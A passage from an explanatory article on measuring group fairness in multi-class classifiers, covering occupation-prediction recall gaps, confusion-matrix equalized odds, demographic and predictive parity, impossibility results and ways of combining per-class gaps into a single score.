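Overall accuracy is a poor way to find a pattern like this. Some gaps favor women and others favor men, so they partly cancel out. Each gender's accuracy also gives the most weight to the occupations where that gender is common, and the classifier tends to recognize that gender best in those occupations. The people it classifies least accurately, such as women in male-dominated occupations, have little effect on the average because there are few of them.

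De-Arteaga and colleagues use surgeons as their main example. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but the bag-of-words classifier recognized only 54.5% of them, compared with 71% of the men. As a result, women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. The researchers call this "compounding imbalance" and prove that it always happens when the minority gender also has the lower recall. The ratio of women to men among the correctly identified surgeons is the original ratio multiplied by the ratio of the recalls, here 54.5/71, or about 0.77.

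The effect grows if each round of selection determines who is available for the next. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which only the people the classifier had identified correctly remained in the pool, and the minority gender's share kept falling. If recall for female and male surgeons stayed fixed, five rounds would reduce women's share from 14.6% to about 4%. Both calculations leave out people whom the classifier wrongly labels "surgeon", who would also reach a real recruiter. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to the idea in political philosophy that people have a duty not to cause harm that builds on earlier injustices. This duty applies here to the extent that past discrimination caused the imbalance.

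### What causes a recall gap?

A recall gap doesn't show why the classifier does worse for one group. Its predictions might depend on words like "she", or the men and women in an occupation might write different biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the first explanation by swapping the gender words in each biography and leaving everything else the same. The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network.

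Deleting them reduced the recall gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Other words still carried information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could predict a person's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% accuracy using the bag of words and 68.2% using the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. The authors suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or have different specialties within an occupation.

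Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, to predict occupations from biographies in the same dataset. For each occupation, they measured the recall gap between women and men, and the change in recall when they swapped the gender words in the same biographies. The gap from swapping was smaller in nearly all occupations. In a few, including DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs.

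Chen and colleagues also built a bag-of-words model and set the weight of every gender word to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect, but most occupations still had a recall gap. A developer who tests a model only by swapping pronouns can therefore miss most of what class-wise recall parity measures. A recall gap alone also doesn't prove that the model responds to gender words.

### Recall gaps in newer language models

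Researchers have since run similar tests on general-purpose language models, which can name an occupation without special training on the biographies. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They varied the first names in a fixed set of biographies of men and women, from almost always male to almost always female, so any difference in recall had to come from the name.

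Over more than 12 million prompts, the models had higher recall in gender-dominated occupations when the name matched the dominant gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same pattern, but An and colleagues held the rest of the biography constant. They also measured how feminine or masculine each name was in the models' internal representations. These measurements had only a limited correlation with the biased predictions, so they aren't yet a reliable substitute for measuring recall.

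*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives figures that show how little accuracy can reveal. It reports the accuracy of Llama-3.1 for each gender on a reduced version of the biographies, along with the root-mean-square of the recall gaps across occupations, a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight. It also tests several existing methods for reducing bias, two of which appear here:

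| Version of Llama-3.1 | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Accuracy gap (points) | Root-mean-square recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.2% | 76.4% | 7.2 | 28.5 |
| With Self-Debiasing | 73.9% | 79.5% | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| With DDP | 74.3% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 30.4 |

The unmodified model's accuracy differs by about 7 points between genders, but its recall must differ by at least 28.5 points in some occupation, because a root-mean-square can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. The DDP method looks like an improvement if you check only accuracy, since accuracy rises for both genders and the gap between them narrows, but the recall gaps get larger. Some of their size may be noise, because a reduced dataset can leave very few women or men in some occupations, where a handful of biographies can change recall by many points.

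These models date from 2024 and are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in newer models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) still uses the method, tracking the recall gap in each of the 28 occupations as language models train repeatedly on synthetic text. Its models choose between only two occupations at a time, so their recalls are hard to compare with those from a choice among 28.

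*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) runs 16 open models on the biographies and compares how often each gender receives each label, instead of measuring recall. This comparison tests demographic parity, which even a perfect model would fail here because the men and women in the data work in the occupations at different rates.

### When is it enough to compare recalls?

Recall measures the share of people in a class whom the classifier labels correctly, but not what it labels the rest. The bag-of-words classifier missed 45.5% of the female surgeons, and that number would be the same whether it labeled them physicians or models. The difference matters because a hospital searching for physicians might still find a surgeon who was labeled a physician, but not one who was labeled a model.

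De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at part of this question. They took the women whose occupation the classifier got right only after the gender words were swapped, and checked which wrong label it had given each woman before the swap. Of the surgeons in this group, it had labeled 4.8% "professor" and 3.8% "physician". Of the rappers, it had labeled 14.7% "model". Recall doesn't distinguish between these errors, just as it didn't distinguish between the missed emergencies in Groups A and B.

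Putzel and Lee describe a case where comparing recalls may be enough. A classifier decides whether each applicant a college has already accepted enters an honors program, receives a scholarship or gets a regular place. Every outcome is favorable, so they argue that differences between groups in how often people wrongly receive each one may not be critical, as long as recall for each class is the same in every group.

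The argument is strongest when the outcomes are also worth about the same. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of the students who merit a scholarship in each of two groups. If it places the missed students from one group in the honors program and gives those from the other a regular place, the recalls are equal, but only the missed students in the first group get anything in place of the money.

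## When does it matter which wrong class a person is given?

Which wrong class a person is given matters whenever the wrong classes have different consequences. A student who should have won a scholarship loses less by being given a place in the honors program than a regular place. Grazioso and colleagues give a harsher example from lending, in which a bank sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject. The bank can misclassify a subprime applicant by upgrading them to prime or by rejecting them. Suppose it wrongly rejects 15% of subprime applicants in one group and 45% in another. Recall for the subprime class could still be 50% in both groups, with the bank upgrading 35% of subprime applicants in the first group and only 5% in the second.

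Multi-class equalized odds rules this out. It requires every cell of the confusion matrix to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = b) for all classes j and k and all groups a and b.

The condition covers many cells. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) calls it "General Label Equalized Odds" and compares each group's rates with those of the whole population. With two groups and K classes, its training method needs 4K² constraints, or 3,136 for the 28 occupations in the biography data. Many of these constraints are redundant because each group's matrix has only 756 free rates.

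### Why not check one label, or only the diagonal?

Sabato and colleagues consider two weaker ways of extending binary equalized odds and reject both, using pairs of three-class confusion matrices as illustrations. The table shows how the classifier labels people from two of the true classes, first in one group and then in two possible versions of a second group. Each entry lists the rates of labels 1, 2 and 3.

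| True class | First group | Second group, same first column | Second group, same diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.00, 0.70 |

One option is to keep the binary formula, which mentions only label 1, and require the first column to match across groups. Sabato and colleagues object that this gives label 1 a special status. Equal opportunity assumes that one label is better to receive than the other, but equalized odds does not. It makes no difference which label the formula uses when there are only two, but with three, the choice determines which disparities the auditor can see.

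The other option, class-wise recall parity, matches only the diagonal, so it treats all wrong labels as having the same effect on people. In the last column of the table, the classifier recognizes 70% of class 3 in both groups, but it gives most of the remaining 30% label 2 in the first group and all of them label 1 in the second. Sabato and colleagues argue that if the classes are diseases, it matters to a patient which wrong diagnosis they receive, and a fair classifier shouldn't make different kinds of mistakes for different groups.

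Full equality has been called the strongest notion of group fairness that depends only on each group's confusion matrix. Selection rates and precision also depend on each group's mix of classes.

### Off-diagonal cells determine the diagonal

Grazioso and colleagues divide the criterion into diagonal equality, which covers the correct labels, and off-diagonal equality, which covers each kind of error. They then prove that off-diagonal equality is equivalent to the whole criterion. Since each row sums to one,

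a_jj = 1 − (sum of a_jk over all k other than j).

If every error rate a_jk is the same in two groups, the recall a_jj must be the same too. With three or more classes, two groups can have the same recall but different error rates.

Grazioso and colleagues still list off-diagonal equality as a relaxation, because exact equality is rare in practice and measuring errors separately can be useful. The equivalence does break down once an auditor allows small gaps. Suppose there are ten classes and the auditor accepts gaps of up to five percentage points in each error rate. For one class, a classifier could label every member of one group correctly but give each of the nine wrong labels to 5% of the other group's members. Every error rate would pass, but recall would be 100% in one group and 55% in the other. An auditor who uses a tolerance therefore has to check the diagonal as well.

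### When one kind of error offsets another

Putzel and Lee define three versions of the criterion, from strict to lenient. They write W^a for the confusion matrix of group a, diag(W^a) for that group's recalls, and FDR^a for its "false detection rates", one per label.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Term-by-term equality of odds | W^1 = W^2 = … for every group |
| Classwise equality of odds | diag(W^1) = diag(W^2) = … and FDR^1 = FDR^2 = … |
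| Equality of opportunity | diag(W^1) = diag(W^2) = … |

The paper defines the false detection rate in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of a group's errors that carry a given label. In the appendix, it is the one-vs-rest false positive rate, which the paper's optimization method uses. Requiring equal rates across groups gives the same result under both definitions if the groups have the same recalls and class mix, but otherwise the two conditions can conflict. In the triage example, Groups C and D have different confusion matrices but the same recall and false positive rate for every class, so they meet the appendix's condition. They fail the main text's condition because "urgent" accounts for 27% of the errors in Group C and 55% in Group D.

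Putzel and Lee illustrate the need for the strict version with a tool that predicts when an offender will commit another crime: within one year, two years, three years or never. If the truth is one year, they say, predicting three is a much worse error than if the truth is two. Classwise equality can't guarantee that such errors are equally common in each group. Suppose two groups each have 100 people in every class, and the classifier labels 70% of each class correctly in both. The groups differ only in these errors:

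| True class and wrong label | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One year, labeled "two years" | 20% | 10% |
| One year, labeled "three years" | 10% | 20% |
| Never, labeled "two years" | 10% | 20% |
| Never, labeled "three years" | 20% | 10% |

The rows for the other two classes are the same in both groups. In each group, these errors put 30 people in "two years" and 30 in "three years", so each class has the same recall and false detection rate in both groups. But the classifier's errors tend to be further from the truth in Group 2, both for people who reoffend quickly and for people who never do, and term-by-term equality would detect this difference.

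Which group is worse off depends on who is harmed. People in Group 2 who reoffend within a year are more likely to get a lenient prediction, which is good for them and bad for their potential victims, while those who never reoffend are more likely to get a harsh one. Comparing each cell separately shows both effects.

### How many people does the classifier treat differently?

Almost any real classifier will fail an exact equality test, so an auditor also needs to know how large the violation is. Sabato and colleagues measure it as the smallest share of the population whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. The calculation has four steps:

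1. Choose a baseline, which is a single confusion matrix meant to apply to every group.
2. For each group and true class, split people into a share 1 − η who receive labels at the baseline rates and a share η who receive labels at some other rates, so that actual rates = (1 − η) × baseline rates + η × other rates.
3. Find the smallest η that makes this possible. No rate can be negative, so 1 − η is the smallest ratio of an actual rate to its baseline rate.
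4. Add up the people in all the η shares, divide by the population, and look for the baseline that makes the result as small as possible.

In the triage example, missed emergencies are labeled "urgent" in Group A and "routine" in Group B. If Group A's rates are the baseline, nobody in Group A counts as treated differently. The baseline rate of labeling emergencies "urgent" is 30% and Group B's rate is zero, so the smallest ratio is zero and all of Group B's emergency patients, who make up half of all emergency patients, count as treated differently.

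A better baseline labels every emergency correctly. The smallest ratio is then the recall, 0.7 in both groups, so η is 0.3. No baseline gives a smaller η, because any wrong label in it would be one that the classifier never gives to emergency patients in one of the two groups. The other classes work the same way, so the measure is 0.30, or 180 of the 600 patients. These are all the patients the classifier mislabels, since the two groups share no type of error.

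For Groups C and D, the measure is zero when their matrices are identical, even though their one-vs-rest false positive rates for "emergency" differ by 0.20. It is 0.11 for the unequal matrices that pass the classwise test, where the best baseline leaves 30 emergency patients and 80 urgent patients out of 1,000 treated differently.

The measure is a share of people, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and auditors can compare it directly with the error rate. Sabato and colleagues contrast it with sums of absolute gaps, which stay close to zero when a label is rare, and with ratios, which can grow without limit. A true class that makes up 1% of the population can add at most 0.01 to the total, however unequally the classifier treats its members, which qualifies their claim that the measure remains meaningful for rare diseases. In their cancer experiments, they divide the results by how common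 each cancer is.

With two classes, the measure can be calculated exactly by trying a short list of baselines. With more classes, Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient exact method, so they calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they consider one label at a time. In the example, 30% of Group A's emergency patients and none of Group B's are labeled "urgent". With a baseline of 0%, the average deviation across the two groups is 15%, which is half the true value. A low lower bound therefore isn't evidence that a classifier is fair. The upper bound comes from a computer search for a good baseline.

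Some of the difference between two matrices may also be due to chance. Dentcheva and Tian propose checking this with Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the number of people in each cell with the number expected if the groups had the same rates. They run one test for each true class and divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of classes. For emergencies in Groups A and B, the chi-square statistic is 60 with two degrees of freedom, which is far too large to be due to chance. If each group had only 10 emergency patients, with the same percentages, the statistic would be 6 and the p-value about 0.05, well above the threshold of 0.017 for three classes, although the test is only approximate with so few patients. Dentcheva and Tian would declare a classifier fair if it passed every test, but a classifier can pass just because the sample is small.

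### Is full equality too strict?

One objection to multi-class equalized odds is that it imposes a large number of conditions, which is why, according to Grazioso and colleagues, researchers developed relaxations. Another is that it treats trivial and grave errors alike. A five-point gap between the rates at which female and male surgeons receive a given wrong label violates the criterion equally whether that label is "physician" or "model".

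In simulations with three classes and three groups, Putzel and Lee found that making the whole matrix match across groups reduced accuracy by about as much as making only the diagonal match. This is some evidence that the extra conditions needn't reduce accuracy much further, though the result could be different with many classes.

Sabato and colleagues answer the second objection with label mappings. Before measuring unfairness, the auditor declares that certain labels count as the same for people of a given true class. In their example, a system predicts how people will vote, and an auditor might treat two similar parties as interchangeable wrong answers. The auditor can also treat all errors as equivalent, which reduces the criterion to class-wise recall parity.

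In the triage example, a hospital might treat "urgent" and "emergency" as the same error for a routine patient, since either label gets them seen sooner than necessary. It could still keep every label separate for patients whose true class is urgent or emergency. Each true class contributed 0.10 to the total of 0.30 for Groups A and B, so the measure would fall to 0.20. If the hospital treated all errors as equivalent, the measure would fall to zero.

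A mapping never increases the measure, because applying it to both parts of the mixture explains the merged labels with the same η shares.

The same property leaves room for abuse, because a developer who wants a better score can declare more errors equivalent without any risk of making the score worse. It would be safer to choose the mapping before seeing the results and to publish the unmapped figure alongside the mapped one. Mappings also can't express how much worse one error is than another. A hospital can say that two errors are equally bad or that they are different, but not that one is ten times worse.

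### Penalizing unequal risk

Dentcheva and Tian train the classifier with a penalty that grows as the groups' risks move apart, rather than requiring the groups to have equal rates. The risks are "contextual", meaning that they are calculated separately for each group. To calculate them, Dentcheva and Tian use coherent risk measures, a tool from finance that turns a range of possible losses into one number and, unlike a plain average, can give extra weight to bad outcomes.

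The training objective has three levels:

1. For each true class and group, calculate the risk from the classifier's losses on those people. The loss is high when a wrong class scores close to or above the true one.
2. For each true class, average the groups' risks and add a penalty for the difference between them.
3. Average the results over the classes and add a penalty for differences between classes.

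With two groups that make up shares π₁ and π₂ of a class and have risks r₁ and r₂, the second level is

π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + κπ₁π₂|r₁ − r₂|,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the groups are the same size and κ is 1. Risks of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.4 plus a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Risks of 0.45 in both groups give 0.45, so training would prefer the equal risks even though the average risk is higher.

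This makes the requirement softer, but it doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. The loss depends on how the highest wrong-class score compares with the true class's score, not on which wrong class has that score. If a classifier labeled one group's missed emergencies "urgent" and the other's "routine", with the same losses in both groups, the penalty would be zero.

The experiments don't test this either, because they use tasks with only two classes. One is the usual income prediction from the Adult census data. The other is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, with classifiers trained on data from California and tested on eight states. Dentcheva and Tian ran each experiment 100 times and divided the lowest group's recall by the highest group's, so 1 means equal recall:

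| Task | Groups | Ordinary linear classifier | Risk-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2, by sex | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Income | 3, by race | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Insurance | 2, by sex | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insurance | 5, by race | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Insurance | 10, by sex and race | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The improvement remained when the researchers randomly changed the recorded group of 20% of the people in the income training data. The ratio was still 0.95 for sex and 0.87 for race. An older method, which limits the statistical association between group and prediction, did equally well for sex on the income data but slightly worse for race. The risk-based classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a little higher than the ordinary classifier's on the income data. On the insurance data, it was about the same overall but lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas.

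On income by sex, raising the penalty for differences between groups from zero to its maximum increased the ratio from 0.85 to 0.95. On insurance, it had almost no effect, and the gains came mainly from the penalty for differences between classes.

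## What do selection rates and precision for each class add?

Recalls and confusion matrices sort people by their true class, while selection rates and precision start from the label each person receives. Selection rates show what share of a group receives each label, and precision shows how far someone reading a label can rely on it to be correct. A full set of one-vs-rest tables contains both measures.

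### Equal shares of every label

Multi-class demographic parity requires each label to be equally common in every group:

P(Ŷ = k | G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b) for every label k and every pair of groups a and b.

With two labels, one comparison is enough, since equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates. With more labels, the approvals can differ in kind. Grazioso and colleagues use the example of a bank that offers micro-loans, standard credit and premium credit lines. If 15% of applicants in one group get a premium line, then 15% in every other group must get one too. Suppose the bank also refuses some applicants:

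| Decision | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-loan | 10% | 40% |
| Standard credit | 35% | 15% |
| Premium line | 15% | 5% |
| Refused | 40% | 40% |

The bank approves 60% of applicants in each group, so an auditor who compared only approvals and refusals would find no gap. But applicants in Group 2 are four times as likely to get a micro-loan and a third as likely to get a premium line.

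Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, measure the violation as the largest gap over all the labels, which is 30 percentage points here. They call a classifier "ε-fair" if this gap is at most a chosen tolerance ε. They admit that the choice of ε has no convincing interpretation, and mention a rule of thumb that allows 0.2. That is a lax standard when there are many labels, because most labels then go to a small share of people. A bank could pass while giving premium lines to 19% of one group and nobody in another.

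Alghamdi and colleagues use the ratio of each group's rate to the rate in the whole population. If the two groups above are the same size, 10% of all applicants get a premium line, and each group's rate is 50% above or below that. Rates of 3% and 1% would give the same result, although the gap would be only two points. A ratio therefore detects disparities in rare labels that a tolerance of 0.2 would allow, but it also varies more when few people receive the label.

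### When the true class is missing or suspect

Demographic parity is useful when nobody knows the true classes. Denis and colleagues mention a hiring tool that gave applicants one to five stars and favored men for technical jobs. An employer can't easily find out whether a rejected applicant deserved two stars or four, but can count how many stars men and women received. Because demographic parity doesn't depend on the true classes, the method Denis and colleagues propose for correcting a classifier needs labeled data only for training. It then adjusts the classifier's scores for each group using a second dataset, which records people's features and group but not their true class.

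Sometimes an auditor has a record of the true classes but shouldn't trust it. Suppose loan officers used to put creditworthy applicants from one group in too low a tier, and the bank treats those decisions as the truth. A classifier that copied them perfectly would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Grazioso and colleagues therefore call these criteria "conservative". They call independence "non-conservative" because enforcing it usually changes how outcomes are distributed.

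Such a change does harm when the groups really differ. Suppose a disease affects 8% of one group and 2% of another. A perfect diagnostic classifier would have a selection-rate gap of six percentage points, and a developer could close it only by missing sick people in the first group or telling healthy people in the second that they are sick. Grazioso and colleagues consider separation and sufficiency more relevant to most clinical uses.

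### Comparing like with like

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise between ignoring people's circumstances and relying on a recorded true class. The auditor divides people into strata, such as income bands, and requires equal selection rates within each one:

P(Ŷ = k | G = a, R = r) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b, R = r) for every label k, every stratum r and every pair of groups a and b.

Binary versions already existed, and Grazioso and colleagues extend the definition to many classes. The following bank violates ordinary demographic parity for premium lines but satisfies the conditional version:

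| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a high income | 60% | 20% |
| High-income applicants who get a premium line | 30% | 30% |
| Other applicants who get a premium line | 5% | 5% |
| All applicants who get a premium line | 20% | 10% |

The whole ten-point gap comes from the difference in incomes. That excuses the bank only if income is a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently, which we can't determine from the data. Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of strata to "objective justification" in EU law on indirect discrimination. Under that rule, a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

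Conditioning on a stratum can hide a disparity when the stratum is a proxy for the group. If a bank's auditor compares applicants only within the same neighborhood, and nearly everyone in each neighborhood belongs to one group, the auditor has few people to compare across groups. A bank that gave worse loans to a whole neighborhood would pass. Conditioning can also hide the rule that causes the disparity. Suppose an employer requires a degree for a job that doesn't need one, and fewer people in one group have degrees. Selection rates may be equal among applicants with degrees and are zero for everyone without one, so an audit that conditions on degrees finds nothing wrong.

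Conditional demographic parity becomes multi-class equalized odds when the auditor uses the true class as the stratum. The two conditions differ only in which facts about a person the auditor accepts as grounds for a different outcome.

Conditioning doesn't always shrink the gap. When Grazioso and colleagues stratified the three-class Adult data by whether people were born in the United States, the gap between men and women rose from 0.323 to 0.333. On the student data, with groups defined by gender and international status, adding strata raised the gap from 0.484 to 0.709. Some of that increase is probably noise, because the conditional score is the largest gap in any stratum and small strata give unreliable rates.

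### Equal reliability for every label

Multi-class predictive parity requires each label to be correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = b) for every label k and every pair of groups a and b.

Grazioso and colleagues illustrate the binary version with a hiring tool that invites applicants to interviews. If 80% of the invited applicants in one group are qualified but only 50% in the other, recruiters may come to trust invitations to the second group less. This distrust would add another bias, which would also affect the second group's qualified applicants.

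The multi-class definition covers every label, so it is stricter than the usual binary metric even when there are just two. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people in each group for a disease:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled sick | 100 | 100 |
| Labeled sick and truly sick | 80 | 80 |
| Labeled healthy | 900 | 900 |
| Labeled healthy and truly healthy | 891 | 810 |

The label "sick" is right 80% of the time in both groups, so binary predictive parity holds. But "healthy" is right 99% of the time in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2, so a person labeled "healthy" is ten times as likely to be sick in Group 2 as in Group 1. This difference violates predictive parity only under the multi-class definition.

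The multi-class definition is equivalent to full sufficiency when there are only two labels, because anyone wrongly given one label must belong to the other class. It is weaker with three or more labels, so Groups A and B in the triage example could satisfy it and still fail sufficiency.

Covering every label makes sense in a multi-class task because a decision maker often cannot safely ignore any of them. A nurse, for example, acts on "routine" as well as on "emergency". However, the auditor needs enough people with each label in each group, because precision is undefined if nobody in a group receives a label and unreliable if only a handful do.

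### Why not add the precisions together?

Purificato, Boratto and De Luca extended four binary metrics to many classes for user modeling, in which a system predicts characteristics such as a person's age range. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the measure called "overall accuracy equality" adds up a group's precision for each label and requires the total to be the same in every group.

Despite the name, this isn't accuracy parity. Accuracy is an average of the precisions in which each label counts in proportion to how often the classifier assigns it:

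accuracy = q_1 × precision_1 + q_2 × precision_2 + … + q_K × precision_K,

where q_k is the group's selection rate for label k. The sum drops these weights. It therefore runs from 0 to K instead of from 0 to 1, and a label that five people receive counts as much as one that 5,000 receive. Three groups with the same total show what it can miss:

| | Precision for labels 1, 2, 3 | Selection rates for labels 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy | Sum of precisions |
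|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90%, 70%, 50% | 60%, 20%, 20% | 78% | 2.1 |
| Group 2 | 90%, 70%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 62% | 2.1 |
| Group 3 | 50%, 70%, 90% | one third each | 70% | 2.1 |

Groups 1 and 2 have the same total but differ by 16 points in accuracy. Groups 1 and 3 also have the same total, even though label 1 is far more reliable in Group 1 and label 3 is far more reliable in Group 3. Grazioso and colleagues recommend comparing the precisions label by label rather than comparing totals. Alghamdi and colleagues also use the name "overall accuracy equality", but for a condition on the actual share of correct predictions.

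### Which criteria can hold together?

A classifier can in principle satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency at once when groups have the same class mix, but these criteria start to conflict when the mixes differ.

Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when groups have different class mixes, however many classes there are. A group's overall class mix is the average of the class mixes among the people who receive each label, weighted by the group's selection rates. If every group has the same selection rates (independence) and the same class mix among the people who receive each label (sufficiency), the groups' overall class mixes must be equal too.

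Separation and sufficiency conflict because classifiers give the same label to people from different true classes. Suppose a classifier labels some urgent patients and some routine ones "urgent", at the same rates in both groups. The ratio of urgent to routine patients among those with that label then depends on the ratio in the group as a whole, so the label has the same makeup in both groups only if the groups have the same overall ratio. Grazioso and colleagues prove that if the classifier sometimes gives one particular label to members of every true class, separation and sufficiency can't both hold when class mixes differ. An earlier proof for many classes needed the much stronger assumption that every combination of group, true class and label occurs.

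In a two-class problem, any classifier that makes some mistakes but isn't always wrong meets this condition. With three classes, some classifiers that make mistakes don't meet it, and separation and sufficiency can then both hold. Suppose a classifier recognizes every emergency and never labels anyone else "emergency", but labels 20% of urgent patients "routine" and 20% of routine patients "urgent". One group is 40% emergencies, 30% urgent and 30% routine, and another is 20%, 40% and 40%. In both groups, the label "emergency" is always right, and "urgent" and "routine" are each right 80% of the time, with all the errors coming from the other of those two classes, so separation and sufficiency both hold. This works only because the classifier never confuses emergencies with anything else and because urgent and routine patients are equally common within each group, so auditors are unlikely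 to see it in practice.

With three or more classes, a useful classifier can also satisfy both independence and separation when groups have different class shares. With two classes, if groups have different shares of positives but the same recall and false positive rate, their selection rates match only if recall equals the false positive rate. Such a classifier is useless because it selects positives and negatives equally often. Researchers already knew that this argument doesn't extend beyond two classes, and Grazioso and colleagues state exactly when both criteria can hold.

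The next example uses one confusion matrix for two groups with different class mixes:

| True class | Labeled emergency | Labeled urgent | Labeled routine | Share of Group 1 | Share of Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Urgent | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Routine | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Separation holds because both groups share the matrix. In each group, the selection rate is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.38 for "emergency" and 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.31 for each of "urgent" and "routine". Independence therefore holds too, and the classifier isn't useless, since it correctly labels 80% of emergencies.

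The example works because the classifier can't tell urgent patients from routine ones, and the groups differ only in how many they have of each. Replacing an urgent patient with a routine one changes the class mix but not the chance of any label. In general, let d_j be the difference between the groups in the share of class j. Independence and separation coexist when

d_1 a_1k + d_2 a_2k + … + d_K a_Kk = 0 for every label k,

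where a_jk is the rate at which members of class j receive label k. In the terms of linear algebra that Grazioso and colleagues use, the differences must lie in the "null space" of the classifier's matrix, which is the set of changes in class mix that leave every selection rate as it was. Such changes exist only if the matrix's rank, the number of its rows that aren't combinations of the others, is below K. The rank must also be at least 2, because at rank 1 all the rows are identical and the label carries no information about the true class. With two classes, no number satisfies both requirements.

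Different class proportions can produce the same selection rates even if no two rows are identical. For example, if the row for urgent patients were halfway between the rows for emergencies and routine patients, a group's share of urgent patients could fall by 20 percentage points and its shares of the other two classes could each rise by 10 without changing its selection rates.

Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare in practice. The differences in class mix come from the population, while the matrix depends on the model, the training choices and even the random numbers used in training, so the two have no reason to line up. Better classifiers also tend to break the balance. If the classifier in the table labeled 80% of urgent patients and 80% of routine patients correctly, and spread its errors for each evenly among the other classes, the selection rates for "urgent" and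 "routine" would differ between the groups by 14 percentage points. A developer who wanted to keep satisfying both criteria would have to give up that improvement.

Groups with different class mixes can match on two of the three rates (recall, selection rate and precision) in every class, but not on all three. Precision equals the class's share of the group times its recall, divided by its selection rate, so if all three rates match and the recall isn't zero, the class shares must match too. In the table above, the groups have different class mixes but the same recalls and selection rates, so their precisions differ. Precision for "urgent" is 58% in Group 1 and 29% in Group 2, and the figures are reversed for "routine". Both groups have an accuracy of 59% and precisions that sum to 1.71.

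## How should many gaps be combined into one score?

An audit that covers every class produces many gaps. The biography data has 28 occupations, so comparing women's recall with men's gives 28 gaps. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) divides the people in that data into four groups, by gender and by whether their home country is wealthy. Four groups make six pairs, which gives 168 recall gaps, or 4,704 gaps if the auditor compares every cell of the confusion matrix. It's hard to rank two classifiers from lists this long, so auditors usually reduce them to a single score.

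Han and colleagues describe combining the gaps in two steps, first across groups within each class and then across classes. The order matters because an auditor who averaged over classes first would get each group's balanced accuracy, which hid the 40-point gap in emergency recall between Groups E and F.

### The main formulas

With two groups, the first step gives one gap per class. We write g_k for the gap in class k and w_k for the share of people who belong to that class. The table shows four summaries of the gaps for two imaginary classifiers with 28 classes. Classifier 1 has a gap of 0.28 in one class and none elsewhere, while Classifier 2 has a gap of 0.05 in every class.

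| Summary | Formula | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest g_k | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mean | (g_1 + … + g_K) / K | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Root mean square | √((g_1² + … + g_K²) / K) | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| Weighted by class size | w_1 g_1 + … + w_K g_K | 0.001 to 0.083 | 0.05 |

Classifier 2 is much fairer by the maximum, Classifier 1 is much fairer by the mean, and the two are almost equal by the root mean square. The weighted score for Classifier 1 depends on which class has the gap. With the class sizes in the biography data, it is 0.001 if the gap is among rappers and 0.083 if it is among professors.

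Han and colleagues point out that the first three are versions of one formula, the generalized mean:

((g_1^p + … + g_K^p) / K)^(1/p).

A power mean with exponent p gives the mean of the gaps when p is 1 and their root mean square when p is 2. As p grows, the largest gaps count for more and the result approaches the maximum. The choice of p matters more when there are more classes. With two classes, the root mean square is always at least 71% of the maximum, but with 28 it can be as little as 19%.

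An auditor can also apply the ratio rule of Alghamdi and colleagues to recall:

|recall in group a / recall in the whole population − 1| ≤ α for every group and class.

Because every group and class has to pass, this is also a kind of maximum. The result depends on group sizes. Suppose recall in some class is 84% for one group and 56% for the other. If the groups are equally large, population recall is 70%, and both groups deviate from it by 20% of its value. If the lower-recall group makes up only a tenth of the class, population recall is 81% and that group deviates by 31%, although the gap between the groups is still 28 percentage points.

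### What does each summary treat as important?

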